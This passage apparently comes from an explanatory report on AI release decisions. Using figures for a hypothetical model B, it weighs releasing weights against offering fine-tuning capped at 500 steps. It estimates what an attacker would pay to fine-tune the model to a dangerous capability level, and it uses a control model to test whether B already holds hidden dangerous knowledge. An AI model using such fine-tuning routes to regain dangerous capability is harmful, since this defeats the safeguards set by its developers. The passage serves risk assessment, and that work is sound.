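We can now apply all three views to model B. Suppose the danger level is 0.70, which B reaches after 1,609 steps on its way to 0.80. This training would cost an attacker $800,000, mostly for data, while the cheapest existing route costs $1 million. A control model that starts from the same score but has never seen the dangerous material needs 1,700 steps. The company is considering releasing the weights or offering fine-tuning with an enforced cap of 500 steps.

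| View | Figure it relies on | Release the weights? | Offer capped fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest reachable level matters | Final level of 0.80, above 0.70 | No | Yes, if 0.50 is the most any customer can reach within the cap |
| Slowing acquisition protects | $800,000, against $1 million for existing models | Perhaps, if altered copies are unlikely to spread | Yes, with a margin for better methods |
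| Speed shows what the model knows | 1,609 steps, against 1,700 for the control | No verdict, but little sign of hidden knowledge | Yes, if harmless text does not raise the score either |

People with either view agree about the capped service because the company can enforce the limit. They disagree about the release because they differ on whether altered copies will spread after the first success. If copies spread, one group pays the $800,000 on behalf of all the others, whereas attackers working in secret would each have to pay it.

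The control matters to this disagreement, although it does not settle the release decision. If the control had needed 16,000 steps instead of 1,700, B would probably have held much of the knowledge from the start. The $800,000 estimate would then be doubtful, because most of it pays for specialist data, and an attacker might be able to recover the knowledge with cheaper text. The company would have to try training B on unrelated text and on part of the dangerous material before relying on the estimate.
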